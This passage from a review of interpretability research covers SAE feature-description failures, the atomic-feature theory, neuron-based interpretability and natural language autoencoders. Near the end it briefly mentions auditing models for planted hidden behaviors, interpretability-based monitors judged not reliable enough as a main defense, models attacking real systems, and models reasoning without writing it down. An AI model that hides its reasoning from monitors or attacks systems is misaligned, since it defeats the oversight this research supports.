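where $n_k$ is the number of explainers that contributed to group $k$ and $W_k$ is the total weight of its phrases. Each explainer has a weight of 1, which it divides equally among its phrases. For example, suppose two explainers write only "missing information", and the third writes "missing items" and "legal citations". The group about missing things has a weight of 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 and includes all three explainers, so it counts in full. "Legal citations" counts for nothing because only one explainer wrote it. The score is 2.5/3 ≈ 0.83.

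The expert works through three stages:

- **Structure.** The expert compares the examples of two features whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.40, and decides whether the boundary between them is arbitrary.
- **Description.** For each remaining feature, the expert decides whether the descriptions match the examples.
- **Source of the failure.** If they don't match, the expert decides whether the explainers missed something or the feature has no pattern.

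These stages lead to five diagnoses, each with its own repair:

| Diagnosis | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two similar features divide one concept arbitrarily | Treat the pair as one unit, or retrain the SAE |
| Well explained | The descriptions match the examples | Keep the feature and its best description |
| Missed syntax | No description mentions a shared word ending, word piece or symbol | Redescribe it with a prompt that asks about form |
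| Missed context | No description mentions a shared topic, domain or tone | Redescribe it with longer excerpts and a prompt that asks about context |
| Noisy activation | The examples share no pattern and the explainers disagree | Leave the feature out of the analysis, or retrain the SAE |

Kim and colleagues suggest retraining, targeted prompts and filtering, but they didn't build or test any repairs.

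The classifier uses summary statistics, such as a feature's scores and the explainers' agreement. At each stage, the expert first labels typical cases, then cases near the classifier's decision boundary, and finally cases that two other classifiers label differently. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours labeling. They gave final diagnoses to between 85 and 106 features by hand, so more than 99% of the results below come from the classifiers.

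| Diagnosis | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

If the labels are right, about 45% of the features are noise, and better prompts would help with fewer than 10%. The first figure is much less certain than the agreement between the experts suggests. To check the labels, one of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 diagnosed the 233 features that at least one expert had labeled by hand. Kim and colleagues then scored the labels by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five diagnoses. The experts' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifiers' labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The second range probably understates how well the classifiers perform across the whole dictionary,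 because DECODE steers experts toward ambiguous features.

The hand labels still support the main result, but in a weaker form. Excluding splitting, the experts diagnosed 81 failures by hand and labeled 61 of them (75%) as noise. The share was 84% to 90% after the classifiers extended the labels.

"Noise" here also means only that an expert saw no pattern in 20 activating examples. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that output features and features with several meanings may need a category of their own. Retraining the SAE would be the wrong fix for an output feature, so it makes sense to check a feature's effect on the output before calling it noise.

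Conversely, a feature whose description is too broad could easily count as well explained, because experts see only activating examples and the scores use random inactive texts. One expert asked for a way to enter new text and see whether the feature activates, which would help catch overly broad descriptions.

Human judgment caught many failures that scores alone missed. A baseline that used only score thresholds recognized 10% of the noisy features and labeled 58% of them well explained. The experts recognized 67% to 87%, counting the classifiers' labels. The baseline may be unfairly weak, because its default threshold for a good description was an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 that guessing gives.

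Combining all three experts raised macro-F1 from about 0.4 to 0.62, but mostly because hand labels replaced classifier labels. That replacement added 158 correct labels, while majority voting added only nine. A second expert therefore seems more useful for labeling different features than for checking the first expert's work, except on borderline cases.

The order in which people looked at the evidence also mattered. One expert read the explainers' shared phrases before the examples. For feature 10361, the phrase was "missing", and the expert rejected the description because few examples contained that word. The expert then looked more closely and saw that the examples expressed the same idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". This expert reversed three judgments of this kind, while the two who began with the examples reversed none.

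### Whether dictionary features are the right units

If almost half of the features in a dictionary are noise, the problem may be the method rather than the individual features. SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds learn partly different features, which is hard to explain if every feature is one of the model's own units.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks, meaning practical uses outside interpretability research. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) described the team's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to choosing practical problems and measuring progress on them. Weak results on a task don't prove that the features are meaningless. A probe trained on labels can use every dimension of an activation for one purpose, so it may beat a single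 feature even if the feature represents something real.

A more basic doubt is whether the things a model represents have to add up to its activations. Suppose the activation on "lease" is the sum of three directions, one for contracts, one for property and one for things that last a limited time. Later layers could read each direction separately, and they could also read "lease" from the combination. An SAE's features have to add up to the activation, so it can't include the three general features and a "lease" feature all at full strength without counting something twice. If it learns a single feature for "lease", the three general features won't fire on that word, even though the model may use them there.

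*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* accepts much of the instability and offers an explanation for it. Its "recovery principle" is that, if true atomic features exist, an SAE too small to hold them all will learn the most common ones in its training text. Larger SAEs should keep these and add rarer ones. Two dictionaries can then differ in many features and still both contain real ones.

The paper explains this with an imaginary vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save space by using the single word "sidewalktree", but would then need a second word, such as "nosidewalk", to describe a tree by itself. Separate words for trees and sidewalks are more efficient once the two appear apart often enough. The theory requires a similar condition for features, adjusted for cases where a specific feature always comes with a general one.

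The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into one vector, and tested three predictions.

- Common features should persist as dictionaries grow. About 70% of the features that SAEs with about 4,000 features recovered had a match in *every* one of the five larger sizes.
- SAEs trained on different text should share the features common in both. Among five kinds of text, each pair of SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their features. Principal components mostly shared none and at most 15%.
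- Large dictionaries should contain both general and specific features. For word prefixes, geography and species, recovery at every level was best with about 65,000 or 131,000 features. Some general features became harder to find as the dictionary grew and then returned at larger sizes.

The last result is relevant to the "sta" feature because it suggests that a larger dictionary could recover a feature without the gap. Adding features may not be enough, though, since the result also depends on choosing the right sparsity.

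These results are good evidence that SAE features aren't arbitrary, but they don't show how well the theory holds for the residual stream of a chat model, where most of the descriptions discussed here come from. Under the theory, rare features should also be the last to become stable, so a feature for a rare kind of deception, which a safety researcher might especially want, could still differ from one dictionary to the next. Even a stable feature may not be something the model learned, since SAEs also find features in randomly initialized models.

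### The return to neurons

Some researchers would rather describe the network's own neurons. These are part of the model, so they don't depend on the random seed or training data of a second network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. *Zoom In*, which Cammarata helped write, showed a car detector apparently spreading into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses this combination of neurons, so the network wasn't storing a car feature there. In the same image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons were interpretable at first. After improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data,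 99% to 100% of them were interpretable.

Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that gradually extend to related things. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples might call these meanings unrelated. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% aren't yet understood. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job.

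The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives firmer numbers for a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model, its loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes", or distinct jobs. Most neurons had only one mode, or one far more important than the rest.

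Agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used them to tell activating texts from random ones with 95% accuracy. Texts written from the descriptions could activate neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Both results are impressive, but random texts are easy negatives, and testing for strong activation favors narrow descriptions. A second model also simulated the neurons' strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with the simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron. Tigges and colleagues say their descriptions work best for strong activations and some neurons really are polysemantic.

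Two reports from the Anthropic Fellows Program suggest that many neurons seemed hard to interpret because researchers described only their inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" in response to two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron has the same effect in both contexts, but it appears to have two meanings in a list of the texts that activate it.

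Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Their evidence comes from the J-lens, which reads concepts from intermediate layers by averaging how small changes there affect later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions add a lot of noise to this average and describe an improved version, so the estimate may change with better lenses. A neuron could also have different roles on different inputs, even if it rarely adds two concepts at once.

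The second report, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. As detectors, neurons thus have a weakness similar to that of SAE features, but using them doesn't require training a dictionary.

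Switching to neurons doesn't remove the need for descriptions, which can fail in the same ways. Kim and colleagues say the second and third stages of DECODE also apply to neurons. Neurons leave out attention heads, so they can't be a complete set of units either.

### Translating whole activations into text

Another alternative is to skip the units and describe a whole activation in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbalizer $V$ receives an activation $h$ and writes a text $z$. The reconstructor $R$ receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes

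$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

Like an SAE, this method rebuilds an activation from a compressed version, but the compressed version is a few paragraphs of text. Unlike SAEVerbalizer, it can be trained without examples of correct descriptions.

Both models start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer writes nonsense at first, so the researchers train it to summarize the text that led to the activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation accurately. The share of variance explained rises from about 0.3–0.4 after the first step to 0.6–0.8 after the second. The initial training on summaries and a penalty for drifting too far keep the descriptions readable, which the reconstruction loss alone doesn't require.

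In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results, $\Delta$, gave them a steering vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

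At high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The method starts with words and produces a direction, which is the reverse of describing a feature. It worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

The method has also helped diagnose faults in models. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a likely native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In a test, agents with access to these texts were better at finding a fault planted in a model than agents without them.

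The main weakness is that the texts can contain false details, such as naming a king when the passage mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the texts for several neighboring tokens. The reconstruction reward can't prevent such errors, because most of an activation can be reconstructed from a text that contains a false sentence. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it might also add inferences that the original model never made.

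Unlike a feature description, each of these texts describes one activation on one token, so it doesn't give researchers a fixed feature whose activity they can count across a million documents. Writing several paragraphs for each token also takes far more compute than running an SAE. But someone who wants to know why a model did something odd in one conversation may find these texts much easier to use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a similar reason for the work, saying that earlier tools such as SAEs "don't speak for themselves".

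In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had moved away from fully explaining models through their components. The team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to study model cognition at different levels of abstraction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text looks tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors built on tools that do this, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

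Lindsey also points to recent cases of models attacking real systems, and to evidence that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Both are reasons to want answers quickly, and would apply even if SAE features turned out to be the model's true units.
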